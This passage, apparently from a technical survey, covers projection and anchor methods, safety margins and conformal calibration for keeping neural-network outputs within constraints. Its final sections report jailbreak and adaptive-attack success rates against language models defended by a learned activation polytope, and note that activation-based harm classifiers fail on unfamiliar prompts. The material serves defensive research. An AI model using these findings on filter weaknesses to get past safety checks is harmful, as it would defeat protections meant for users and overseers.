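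Bisection Projection works on any bounded, closed region with a non-empty interior, including non-convex ones. Liang and Chen give conditions under which the predicted anchors are safe, and they prove a bound on how much the bisection can worsen the objective. *Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility* reports in its lay summary that the method satisfied all the constraints, produced solutions similar in quality to those of existing methods, and ran up to 10,000 times as fast as traditional projection. The tests included power-grid management and inventory planning.

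In a non-convex region, the line may leave the safe region and enter it again, and bisection may stop at any of the crossings. The result is still safe, but the bound of R/r no longer applies. An anchor also does not remove the jumps that non-convex regions cause. Suppose the car must steer at least 10 degrees to either side of an obstacle, and the anchor is at 20 degrees right. Raw commands of 0.1 degrees left and 0.1 degrees right now both become 10 degrees right, so there is no jump at the centre. But the jump has moved to 10 degrees left, because that command is safe and stays as it is, while 9.9 degrees left becomes 10 degrees right.

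### Anchors with a proof

*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* objects that a predicted anchor may lie outside the region. A program can test the anchor before using it, but if the anchor fails, the program has no safe point to bisect towards. The paper replaces the second network with a rule that provably gives safe anchors.

The task is to set the output of solar plants on a local electricity network without breaking its voltage and current limits. These limits define a non-convex region. The paper puts upper and lower bounds on the current in each line and uses them to write stricter, convex constraints. Any point that satisfies the stricter constraints also satisfies the real ones. The anchor is then a linear function of the electricity demand and the available sunshine,

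anchor = Wx + w,

where x lists the demand and the sunshine at each node. An optimisation done in advance chooses W and w so that the anchor satisfies the stricter constraints for every x in a given range, with as much room to spare as possible. During use, finding an anchor takes one matrix multiplication. The proof doesn't cover demand or sunshine outside the range.

The paper compares bisection with projection by a conventional solver, starting from the same penalty-trained network:

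| Electricity network | Correction | Outputs within limits | Gap from the best objective | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 nodes | None | 87.2% | 1.71% | – |
| 33 nodes | Nearest point | 100% | 1.89% | 89 ms |
| 33 nodes | Bisection | 100% | 1.95% | 3.2 ms |
| 129 nodes | None | 69.4% | 3.19% | – |
| 129 nodes | Nearest point | 100% | 3.37% | 159 ms |
| 129 nodes | Bisection | 100% | 3.72% | 7.1 ms |

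Bisection was 28 times as fast as projection on the smaller network and 22 times as fast on the larger one. Its less direct path added 0.06 percentage points to the gap on the smaller network and 0.34 on the larger. Most of the gap existed before either correction. A model trained without the penalty had a gap of only 0.08% on the smaller network, but more than half of its outputs broke a limit.

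### Soft-Radial Projection

Schneider and Kuhn go further and keep every output strictly inside the region. Their method, Soft-Radial Projection, first finds the crossing point q(y) on the line from the anchor u₀ to the raw output y. If y is already safe, q(y) is y itself. The method then shrinks the step from the anchor by a factor r:

p(y) = u₀ + r·(q(y) − u₀).

The factor grows with the squared distance ρ between the raw output and the anchor, but never reaches 1. One of the three versions that they tried is

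r = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ),

where ε is between 0 and 1 and λ is positive. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 1, the raw output (3, 3) has ρ = 18 and r = 0.95. The crossing point (1.33, 1.33) becomes (1.27, 1.27), where the left side of the rollover limit is 3.8 instead of 4.

The raw output (6, 6) lies on the same line through the anchor, so bisection would send it to the same crossing point. Soft-Radial Projection sends it to (1.32, 1.32), a little closer to the boundary. The method never gives two raw outputs the same corrected output. Schneider and Kuhn want this property mainly because training gets a weaker signal when a correction sends many raw outputs to one point. The distance from the boundary shrinks towards zero as the raw output grows, so it is not a chosen margin.

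The method also changes outputs that were already safe. The safe command (1, 1) becomes (0.68, 0.68), and to obtain (1, 1) the network has to return about (1.28, 1.28). A network can learn to compensate if it is trained with the layer. Schneider and Kuhn added the layer to a network trained without it. The average gap from the best objective was 24%, compared with 18% for RAYEN, a 2023 method by Tordesillas, How and Hutter that stops at the crossing point and leaves safe outputs unchanged. After further training with the layers, the gaps were 2.9% for the method and 3.6% for RAYEN.

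### Results for Soft-Radial Projection

The main experiments trained each network directly on the task, without labels. In the investment tasks, the network divided money among assets, with a cap on each. The score was the Sharpe ratio, which measures average return relative to its variability. In the taxi task, the network divided New York's taxis among 150 zones, with at most 10% of the fleet in any one zone. The other two tasks were to send goods through a transport network and to set the output of power stations, both at the lowest cost. The table gives averages over five training runs.

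| Task | Measure | Nearest point | RAYEN | Soft-Radial Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 diversified funds | Sharpe ratio (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 50 shares | Sharpe ratio | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 11 industry sectors | Sharpe ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Taxis | Demand served | 72% | 84% | 84% |
| Transport network, 12 nodes | Relative cost gap (lower is better) | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
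| Power grid, 118 nodes | Relative cost gap | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Soft-Radial Projection has a large advantage over projection on the first two investment tasks and on the taxis. Its advantage over RAYEN is clear only for the 11 funds, so most of the benefit seems to come from moving along a line to the anchor, not from staying off the boundary. The result for the funds also depends on the type of network. With a transformer instead of the recurrent network used for the table, Soft-Radial Projection scored 0.56 and projection 0.51, which is well within the variation between runs.

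On the transport network, projection did far better than both Soft-Radial Projection and RAYEN. Those two did equally badly, so the cause is probably that both move outputs along lines to the anchor, not that Soft-Radial Projection also shrinks them. The cheapest plans may leave many routes empty or full, which puts them at corners of the safe region. To reach a corner along a line from the anchor, the neural network has to get the direction exactly right, whereas projection sends a range of raw outputs to the same corner.

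Shrinking has its own drawback when the best output is on the boundary, because the network could reach it only with an infinitely large raw output. Schneider and Kuhn tested this on problems whose solutions all lie on one face of the region. The network missed 6.4% of the possible improvement over the anchor with Soft-Radial Projection and 5.3% with RAYEN.

Both anchor methods were much faster than projection. For the 11 funds, Soft-Radial Projection took 0.76 milliseconds and projection took 5.8. On the power grid, it took 0.85 milliseconds and projection took 2.8 seconds. Training there took 4 seconds instead of about two hours. For a task that needs thousands of corrections a second, the loss of quality on the power grid might be acceptable, but the gap of 1.08 on the transport network would not be.

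### What an anchor method needs

All these methods need a region with a non-empty interior, so that there is room around the anchor in every direction. An equality constraint leaves no such room. For example, the shares of a portfolio must add up to 1, and almost any small change to them breaks this rule. Schneider and Kuhn work inside the flat set where the total is right. They remove from each line's direction the part that would change the total, so only the inequalities are left to check.

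They also need an anchor, though for a fixed region it has to be found only once. For flat-sided regions, Schneider and Kuhn suggest the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. Their method is mainly for fixed regions, since a region that changes with the input can require a new anchor and a new crossing calculation each time. In a power-grid test with changing demand, they calculated anchors in advance for four demand levels and interpolated between them, and all the test outputs were safe.

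### Outputs that never need correction

A network can also be designed so that it can only produce safe outputs. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) describes ConstraintNet, which does this when the safe region is a polytope. Its last layer applies softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the polytope's corners. The polytope is convex, so it contains every such average, and the output is safe whatever the network's parameters are.

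Suppose turn and speed must both be at least zero and must respect the rollover limit. The safe region is then a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). If softmax gives these corners weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the output is their weighted average, (2, 0.6). There is no raw command to correct, and the method needs no anchor. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the output is always strictly inside the triangle, and the car can get arbitrarily close to a full stop but never reach one.

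The corners can change with the input. If the rollover limit rose from 4 to 6, the same weights would give (3, 0.9), even though the best command might not have changed. ConstraintNet therefore takes a description of the constraint as an extra input. Its training on labelled data pairs each example with randomly chosen constraints that all allow the correct answer, so it learns to give the same answer under each.

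One application of ConstraintNet is a cruise control that follows the car in front. The output is a single acceleration, and the safe region is an interval with two corners. The upper limit is the highest acceleration that still lets the car brake in time, without braking too hard or too abruptly, if the car in front keeps its current acceleration. The other application is locating the eyes and nose in a photograph of a face, with the constraint that the eyes must be above the nose. In the published version of the paper, Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues (2021) report that ConstraintNet improved performance on both tasks.

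ConstraintNet needs a list of all the safe region's corners, which can be very long. If the outputs have independent limits, it can treat each one separately, with two corners for each. Constraints that link many outputs can produce too many corners to list. In the taxi task, a corner of the safe region has ten zones at the 10% cap and none of the fleet anywhere else. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose ten zones out of 150, and the network would need a weight for each. For such cases, *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (2024) recommends methods that start from one point strictly inside the region, because their computation grows only with the number of constraints times the number of outputs. In Konstantinov and Utkin's version, the network returns a direction and a number. The layer moves from the starting point in that direction,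 and the number determines what fraction of the distance to the boundary it covers.

Other constraints have their own natural coordinates. In *SLP-ProbHard*, Bekele and D'Oria (2026) predict seven levels of a river's flow, from low flow to high flow, which must be in increasing order and can't be negative. Their model predicts the lowest flow and the increase from each level to the next, and replaces any negative number with zero, which keeps the flows in order. Because a river can run dry, the model also needs to be able to predict a flow of exactly zero, which a softmax or sigmoid would rule out. Bekele and D'Oria recommend such coordinates where they have a clear meaning, and consider projection useful where the safe region is hard to describe directly.

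## How large the safety margin should be

A corrected output needs a safety margin if errors could still make it unsafe. A motor may not carry out a command exactly, a solver may stop early, or the constraint may depend on a wrong prediction. The right margin depends on the size of these errors, so a tiny margin can be enough for a training target but far too small for a command to a real machine.

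### Proportional and fixed margins

Yang and colleagues set the margin in proportion to the correction, with the rule ŷ = y + (1+α)Δy. For example, if the rollover limit is y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4 and the raw output is (3, 3), the step to the boundary is Δy = (−1, −2). With α = 0.1, the corrected output is (3, 3) + 1.1 × (−1, −2) = (1.9, 0.8), which is 0.22 inside the boundary.

Another option is to project onto a tightened region, whose boundary lies a fixed distance m inside the original boundary. For a half-space, this lowers the limit from b to b − m‖a‖. With m = 0.5, the rollover limit drops from 4 to about 2.88, and the projection moves the raw output to (1.78, 0.55).

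The raw outputs in this table all lie on one line perpendicular to the boundary, so projecting with the fixed margin moves them all to the same point.

| Raw output | Distance outside | Proportional margin, α = 0.1 | Fixed margin, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 13) | 13.42 | (1.4, −0.2), 1.34 inside | (1.78, 0.55) |
| (3, 3) | 2.24 | (1.9, 0.8), 0.22 inside | (1.78, 0.55) |
| (2.01, 1.02) | 0.02 | (1.999, 0.998), 0.002 inside | (1.78, 0.55) |
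| (1.95, 0.9) | None (0.11 inside) | Unchanged | (1.78, 0.55) |

The proportional margin, α‖Δy‖, is almost zero for an output that was barely unsafe. For an output far outside the safe region, the margin can be large enough to push the corrected output past another limit. For example, (8, 13) becomes a command with a negative speed. A fixed margin avoids both problems, but it changes some outputs that were already safe, such as (1.95, 0.9).

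A very small margin does little harm in a training target, because the repair loop catches any output that is still unsafe. However, the final check accepts outputs arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the repaired network has no guaranteed margin. An engineer who wants one can enlarge the unsafe region by a fixed distance before starting the repair.

A very small margin is dangerous when a machine carries out the action with some error. If the error can be as large as ε, the proportional margin is too small for every raw output less than ε/α outside the boundary. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that means every output less than 0.5 outside. Such small violations can be the most common. The drone commands that the polynomial layer corrected were typically about 2% beyond the boundary, so α = 0.1 would have given a margin of about 0.2%.

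### A margin for a known error

When there is a bound on the error, the margin follows from it. Write the constraint as g(y) ≤ 0, and suppose that g changes by at most L for each unit that the output moves. If the machine carries out y′ instead of y, and the two are at most ε apart, then

g(y′) ≤ g(y) + Lε.

The executed output is therefore safe whenever g(y) ≤ −Lε, so it is enough to tighten the threshold by Lε.

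For a linear constraint, L is ‖a‖, and the tightened boundary lies exactly ε further in. A smaller margin would not be enough, because an error of size ε directly towards the boundary uses up the whole margin. In the car example L = √5, so allowing for an error of up to 0.1 lowers the limit from 4 to 3.78, and (3, 3) is projected to (1.96, 0.91).

Bounding the error in each component separately can allow a smaller margin. Suppose the turn can be off by 0.1 but the speed by only 0.01. The left side of the rollover limit then changes by at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.12. Combining the two errors into a single distance would give 0.22, nearly twice as much.

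For a curved constraint, L must bound the slope everywhere the output might be, so the margin is usually a little larger than necessary. With the tyre's limit y₁² + y₂² ≤ 4, the slope is at most 4 inside the disc. Allowing for an error of 0.1 therefore lowers the threshold to 3.6, which shrinks the radius by 0.103, slightly more than the 0.1 needed.

The tolerance of an iterative solver is also a known error. If a layer's output may exceed a limit by up to 0.001 when the solver stops, lowering that limit by 0.001 beforehand keeps the output within the original limit. This doesn't work for equality constraints, which can't be tightened.

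The same argument covers prediction errors. A plan may be unsafe if another vehicle deviates from its predicted path. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) shows that if the prediction is off by at most r, and the constraint function changes by at most L per unit of that error, a plan is safe when it meets the constraint by a margin of at least Lr.

### Margins in online learning

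*Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (Zhang and Mo, 2026) studies margins for a controller that learns while it operates. Several sensors share a wireless link, and the controller sets each sensor's share of the airtime in every time slot. The age of a sensor's data must never exceed that sensor's deadline. In the paper's model, the age after each slot is a linear function of the shares, so each deadline defines a half-space. The controller projects its proposed allocation onto the safe region, applies the result, observes the loss, and takes a gradient step to form the next proposal.

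The performance measure is regret, the controller's total cost minus that of a fixed safe allocation. Over T slots, the regret against any such allocation is at most RG√T, where R is the largest distance between two allocations (at most √2) and G bounds the slope of the cost. The average regret per slot therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Their margin theorem tightens each deadline by an amount ξ. The ages then stay at least ξ below the real deadlines, and the regret bound keeps the same form. The theorem assumes that

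- the cost in each slot is convex, with a slope of at most G;
- the controller knows the current ages and the state of the link before it acts;
- every age starts at least ξ below its deadline;
- in every slot, some allocation satisfies all the tightened deadlines.

Zhang and Mo correctly say that the margin shrinks the safe region in proportion to ξ without changing the rate at which regret grows, but their theorem measures regret only against allocations that satisfy the tightened deadlines. The best allocation under the real deadlines may lie in the margin, and the regret bound doesn't include what the controller loses by avoiding it. That loss can grow in proportion to T. A loss of 0.01 per slot adds up to 1 after 100 slots and 100 after 10,000, while √T only rises from 10 to 100.

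A further theorem shows that every deadline is met if ξ ≥ Lε, where ε is an upper bound on the difference between the executed allocation and the computed one. In this problem, L is proportional to the age of the sensor's data, so it changes from slot to slot, and the margin has to be large enough for the largest value of L.

Zhang and Mo tested the rule on four simulated sensors by adding random errors to the allocations. With no margin, errors of size 0.005 caused missed deadlines in 47% of slots. A rate near one half is plausible because projection often leaves the allocation exactly on the boundary, where a random error is about as likely to push it out of the safe region as into it. They then tried 64 combinations of margin ξ and error size ε, and no deadlines were missed when ξ was at least 1.49ε.

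The value 1.49 is the average of L over the test, so the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee this result. The paper's general upper bound on L is √N times the deadline, where N is the number of sensors. That bound is 20 here, which would make the margin about 13 times as large. Measuring L on the actual system can therefore allow a much smaller margin, at the risk of missing a rare large value.

The same paper considers a solver that stops early at a safe allocation near the true projection. Stopping early can't cause a missed deadline, but it increases the regret. Zhang and Mo state that solver errors of order 1/√T keep the regret at order √T, but their bound doesn't support this. The bound adds G√T times the sum of the errors, and T errors of size 1/√T sum to √T, so the added term grows in proportion to T. The errors would have to be of order 1/T for the bound to stay at order √T.

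### Room to brake

A margin may also have to allow for momentum, which is why Dalal and colleagues tightened the limits in their 2018 safety layer. In the ball tasks, the real safe region ran from 0 to 1 in each direction, and the layer used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. In the spaceship tasks, its limits were 0.05 from each wall of a corridor 1 unit wide. They suggest doing the same in a data centre by giving the layer a lower maximum temperature than the operator's.

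The paper gives no formula for these values. As a basic estimate, an object moving at speed v that can slow down at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If a = 1, a margin of 0.05 is enough for speeds up to about 0.32, and twice the speed would need four times the margin. A fixed margin is therefore either too small at high speed or larger than necessary at low speed. The control barrier function that Min and Azizan used for their unicycle handles this better because it limits how fast the vehicle may approach an obstacle at each distance.

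These tasks are also a weak test of how much a margin reduces performance. A gap of 0.1 on every side removes 20% of the ball's range on a line and 49% in a cube. But the targets appeared only between 0.2 and 0.8, so the ball never needed to enter the margin.

### Margins set from data

Often nobody knows a bound on the error, but there are records of past errors. Conformal prediction uses these records to set a margin with a stated probability of being large enough. Suppose there are n past errors, and the margin may be too small with probability at most δ. The margin is then the k-th smallest error, where k is (n+1)(1−δ) rounded up. With 100 errors and δ = 10%, this is the 91st smallest.

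This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order, so the probability that it is no larger than the 91st smallest is at least 91/101, or 90.1%. The argument doesn't assume any particular distribution of errors, but it requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition.

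High reliability requires a lot of data. For δ = 1%, 100 past errors are enough, and the margin is the largest of them. For δ = 0.1% with the same 100 errors, k would be 101. There is no 101st error, so the method sets the margin to infinity. A finite margin at that level requires at least 999 past errors.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) considered a robot that has to plan a path among moving agents such as pedestrians. Separate guarantees for each step can leave the whole plan with no guarantee, because if each of ten steps has a 10% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 100%. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) avoids this by recording the largest scaled error at any step of each past trajectory, so that one margin covers the whole trajectory.

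In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) used such a margin to tighten the region in which a robot plans. They ran plans on the real system and measured how far it strayed from each one. They then used a quantile of these distances as the margin around every obstacle and inside the edge of the goal. They prove that a plan that succeeds under the tightened constraints also succeeds on the real system with the chosen probability. The proof uses the largest deviation over all possible plans for a problem, but the experiments measured ten plans per problem, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

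In one experiment, a simulated drone subject to random disturbances had to fly past five round obstacles using a learned model of its motion. When Natraj and colleagues asked for a 90% success rate, all the plans that the planner returned succeeded. When they asked for only 30%, about 80% succeeded, compared with about 55% for plans made without a margin. The success rates exceed the targets partly because the method controls how far the drone strays from its plan, and a drone can stray further than the margin without hitting anything.

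Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) remove some of this excess in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* by calibrating the margin directly on safety. In one version of their method, a model predicts the constraint function, and the method allows a decision if the predicted value plus a margin is at most zero. For each past case, they find the smallest margin that would have excluded every unsafe decision. The final margin is the conformal quantile of these values.

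Suppose a model predicts a constraint value of u − 2 at speed u, so it treats speeds up to 2 as safe. In fact, only speeds up to 1.9 are safe. At speed 1, the model predicts −1 but the true value is −0.4, so a margin that covers the model's error at every speed has to be at least 0.6. But speed 1 is safe despite this error, and a margin of 0.1 is enough to exclude every unsafe speed. Bao and colleagues prove that their margin is never larger than the one from the usual calibration.

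With probability at least 1−δ, the resulting set contains only safe decisions. If no two cases need the same margin, this probability is at most 1−δ + 1/(n+1), where n is the number of past cases. With 500 past cases and a target of 90%, it is between 90% and 90.2%, so the method barely exceeds its target. The set can still be more cautious than necessary, because the guarantee covers every decision in it, while a controller carries out only one. The probability is an average over cases, so it can be lower for difficult types of cases and higher for easy ones.

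The difference in size can be large. In a test on photographs, a detector proposed up to 100 boxes around objects, and the task was to keep enough of them to cover at least 60% of a given object. With a target success rate of 90%, Bao and colleagues' method kept 12.4 boxes on average and succeeded 90.0% of the time, while the usual calibration kept 82.8 and succeeded 95.2% of the time.

A safety margin is needed only for errors where the system is less safe than predicted. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) counts only these errors. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) points out that a range of equal width on both sides of a prediction can be needlessly cautious.

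The methods in both papers also update the margin during use, because conditions may change after calibration. In the method with one-sided errors, the margin can fall to zero after a run of good predictions and becomes infinite after too many bad ones. An infinite margin rules out every action by the main controller and forces a switch to a safe backup.

### When the margin empties the region

A finite margin can also rule out every output. If the car's turn and speed must also be at least zero, the rollover limit leaves the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). The largest circle that fits inside has a radius of 0.76, so a margin of that size on all three sides leaves a single point, and any larger margin leaves nothing. A margin of 0.5 removes 88% of the area. The loss is worst at sharp corners. The corner at (4, 0) moves to (1.88, 0.5), a distance of more than four times the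 margin.

If the region changes with the input, the margin has to fit the smallest region. On a wet road the rollover limit might be 2 instead of 4. The largest possible margin would then be 0.38, so a margin of 0.5 that worked on a dry road would leave no allowed command.

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, show how to calculate the largest margin that works for every input. They trained networks to run power grids on examples with tightened limits, so that the networks' errors would stay within the real ones. Each limit eⱼ on a quantity gⱼ shrinks by the same fraction. For a given input x, the program finds the output y that leaves the most room, and it then looks for the input where this room is smallest:

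min over x of max over y of minⱼ (eⱼ − gⱼ(y, x))/|eⱼ|.

Any fraction up to this value leaves at least one acceptable output for every input. If the value is zero, at least one input allows no margin.

The largest usable margin is difficult to calculate, and an approximate value may not be safe to use. For linear constraints, a solver that stops early can still provide a value no larger than the true one. The margin may then be smaller than it could be, but the safe region is never empty. For other convex constraints, the approximate value may be too large, which would leave some inputs with no acceptable output. In the power-grid tests, where the constraints were linear, the solver found the exact value in under 20 minutes each time.

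Conformal margins can also leave the safe region empty. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, since an empty set contains no unsafe decisions. Bao and colleagues saw this when they tested the usual calibration on a vehicle that had to keep its distance from a moving obstacle. With a target of 99%, the sets were empty even under the easier of two distance rules, while their own method still found safe manoeuvres.

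The same problem appeared with a language model, Qwen-Flash, which wrote step-by-step solutions to 12,500 mathematics problems. The task was to delete doubtful steps so that all the remaining ones were acceptable in 90% of the problems. The usual calibration deleted every step in nearly all the trials, which meets the target but is useless. The new method met the target and kept 83% to 88% of the steps on average, depending on the version.

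The tightened region can be empty even when the real one is not. The planner that Natraj and colleagues used then returns no plan, even if the original problem has a solution. When no allocation meets every deadline, Zhang and Mo suggest minimizing the largest excess as an emergency action. If the real region is not empty, a controller could instead solve the inner part of Zhao and colleagues' problem and use the output with the most room for the current input. That output would be safe if carried out exactly, but its margin might be too small to cover the machine's error.

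## Whether the safe region can itself be learned

Every method so far needs a constraint that someone can write down. Dalal and colleagues learned how an action changes a temperature, but a person still set the limit. Nobody can set such a limit for harmful text. A request for bomb-making instructions and a question about the history of bombs may share most of their words, and no simple inequality separates them.

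The alternative is to learn the boundary from examples labeled safe or unsafe. This requires labels again, but they only show which side of the boundary each example is on. The geometry of the region still determines the correction. Such labels are easy to collect, since a record of which attacks on a model succeeded is enough. But the quality of the learned region depends on the quality of the examples.

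### Safety Polytope

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learned a safe region inside a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its layers pass forward a list of numbers, the activation, which summarises the text so far. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), treats the activation at one layer as a point and moves it if it is unsafe, without changing the model's weights. The remaining layers then turn the corrected activation into the next token.

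SaP first converts the activation h into 16,384 features, f(h), using a linear layer followed by a ReLU. A penalty keeps most features at or near zero, so that each can stand for a narrower concept. The safe region is a polytope with K facets,

φₖ·f(h) ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K.

Training sets the features, the directions φₖ and the limits ξₖ. A safe example must satisfy every constraint by a margin κ, while an unsafe one must violate at least one constraint by κ. The loss for a safe example is the sum of [κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ]₊ over all constraints. For an unsafe example, it is [κ − φₖ·f + ξₖ]₊ for one assigned constraint, usually the one it violates most.

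Suppose there are two features, each with a limit of 3, and κ = 1. A safe example at (1, 2.5) satisfies both limits but is only 0.5 below the second, so it adds 0.5 to the loss. An unsafe example at (5, 1) exceeds the first limit by 2 and adds nothing, even though it satisfies the second.

To correct an unsafe activation, SaP searches for the safe activation with the smallest sum of absolute changes. Minimising this sum tends to change a few numbers a lot. In the car example, it would move (3, 3) to (3, 0.5) by braking alone, whereas Euclidean projection gives (2, 1).

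SaP's correction is not an exact projection, for two reasons. First, the region is convex in the features but may not be convex in the activations. For example, if the features are [h]₊ and [−h]₊, the linear constraint that they sum to at least 1 allows h ≥ 1 and h ≤ −1 but nothing in between. Second, SaP takes 100 gradient steps on a penalty with fixed weights, so it can stop outside the region. The penalty also includes a term that rewards moving further inside. For Qwen2-1.5B, one of the three models tested, this term's weight was 500 times the weight on violations, so the correction was more like a push into the interior than a projection.

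### Attacks before and after correction

Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine kinds of attack. One sends the model a harmful request unchanged, and the others alter the prompt to try to get such requests past the model's safety training. For each model, the researchers trained the polytope on the three most effective kinds, excluding an adaptive attack that they kept for testing. They labeled every activation in a harmful answer as unsafe, including those for its harmless words. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

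| Model | All nine attacks, before and after | Adaptive attack, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9%, 0.3% | 60%, 2% | 45.8%, 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8%, 3.3% | 100%, 14% | 63.4%, 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6%, 11.8% | 100%, 100% | 52.7%, 52.7% |

Nearly all of the remaining failures on Qwen2 come from the adaptive attack. The other eight attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

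The corrected models also held normal conversations. On MT-Bench, where another language model scores the answers out of ten, Llama2 and Ministral gained 0.6 and 1.1 points and Qwen2 lost 0.5. But under attack, the corrected Ministral could produce incoherent text. Such an answer is harmless, so it would count as a successful defence, but it is much less useful than a clear refusal.

The MMLU scores don't show that the boundary is in the right place. For comparison, the researchers used the same polytope to make the model say "Sorry" whenever an activation fell outside it. Ministral's MMLU score then fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have excluded many activations produced by harmless exam questions. SaP probably kept the score up because its corrections were too small to change the answers.

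A good classifier can give poor corrections. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified Llama2's activations with 97.3% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the polytope. But when the researchers used that network to steer the activations, a gradient-based search for a harmful suffix still succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.4% with SaP. Correcting an activation requires a useful direction across the boundary, in addition to identifying which side the activation is on.

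### What the facets respond to

The training labels don't include categories of harm, yet some facets specialised in particular ones. Chen and colleagues masked the context around particular words in sentences about child abuse and measured how each facet's response changed. One facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Without the feature layer, single facets tended to respond to many categories. Removing that layer also raised the average success rate of attacks on Ministral from 1.7% to 51.5%, though it made little difference on Qwen2.

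Many facets rarely responded to anything in training, which suggests that the polytope had more facets than it needed. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate region for each of 14 categories of harm, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features. On a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, two facets were the best choice for 12 of the categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. From a random start, a smaller model had needed between 5 and 25 facets.

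Uehara and colleagues also tried enclosing the unsafe examples in cones, each with a learned opening angle. A cone that opens to 90 degrees on each side of its axis is a half-space, so cones include flat boundaries as a special case. With one model for all the categories, cones were 95.6% accurate and flat facets were 94.0% accurate. Uehara and colleagues attribute the difference to the flat facets having unequal scales, so it isn't clear evidence that the true boundary is curved.

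### A half-space from two reference motions

A boundary can also come from just two examples. *CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a contextual safety filter for motion generators, which turn a description such as "throw a forward punch" into a movement for a humanoid robot. The robot may punch at a wall but not at a person, and limits on its joints can't express that rule because the movement is the same in both cases.

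Someone writes the rule in words, naming an unsafe behaviour and whom it would hurt. The generator then produces an unsafe reference motion, u, from that description and a safe reference, s, from a harmless version of the command. For any motion x, the filter calculates

m(x) = −(x − s)·(u − s)/‖u − s‖.

This is the signed distance from x to a flat boundary that passes through s at right angles to the line from s to u. It is positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side.

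Suppose two numbers describe a motion, with s = (1, 0) and u = (5, 3). The motion (4, 2) has m = −18/5 = −3.6, so it is 3.6 outside the safe region. Projection moves it straight back by that distance, to (1.12, −0.16). The filter can also pull the motion a chosen fraction γ of the way towards the safe reference s. With γ = 0.5, it first moves (4, 2) halfway to s and then projects, which gives (1.06, −0.08). If there is only one rule, projecting first and then moving halfway to s gives the same result.

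The safe reference s works like an anchor point, except that it lies on the boundary. All the rules share it, so the safe region is never empty, however many rules apply. But any motion that goes even slightly further towards u than s does counts as unsafe, so a poor choice of s can exclude many harmless motions.

A rule applies only when the command resembles an unsafe description or the robot's camera detects someone the rule protects. The generator refines each motion over several steps, and the filter corrects the estimate of the finished motion during those steps. Neither the generator nor the filter needs training for this.

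Yang, Hou and colleagues tested the filter on four generators and 2,688 motions in total, using six rules against hurting people, children or animals. They measured danger separately from m, by counting bursts of fast movement with an arm or leg extended. The filter cut these by 90% on three generators and 80% on the fourth. Between 88% and 100% of harmless motions either changed very little or moved closer to the chosen safe version. The right rules applied in every unsafe case, but the researchers supplied the list of people and objects in each scene, so this benchmark doesn't include camera errors.

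The filter worked least well on MotionHiFlow, a generator that represents motions in a compressed code. The safe and unsafe references were hard to tell apart for this generator, so the filter needed a stronger pull towards the safe one. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means standing still, the filter changed harmless motions by 0.64, compared with 0.21 on the best generator. *AnySafe* (2025) reports a similar problem with a robot safety filter that takes its constraint from a user's reference image. Distances in the robot's learned representation did not predict failure well until the researchers trained an extra network to reshape them.

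On a real Unitree G1 robot, the filter blocked punches at a person, allowed a punch at a pillar, and redirected a strike when someone walked into view. These were demonstrations with no reported success rate. The benchmark's danger measure would miss a slow shove. The boundary also depends on how well the generator performs the unsafe behaviour, because a weak kick would make a poor unsafe reference.

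### When the boundary is in the wrong place

If the learned boundary is wrong, even a perfect projection can yield an activation that satisfies every learned constraint while the text is still dangerous. Supporters can reply that measured harm falls, often by a lot, and that there is little to lose because the base model is unchanged. The strength of this reply depends on whether the boundary holds for cases unlike its training examples.

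*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that similar boundaries can fail almost completely on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers trained on activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts had accuracy above 98% on prompts from the same datasets. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, they detected at most 43%, and in several cases less than 1%.

The classifiers had learned the form of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", the classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Projection onto such a boundary would change the style of a request without making it less dangerous.

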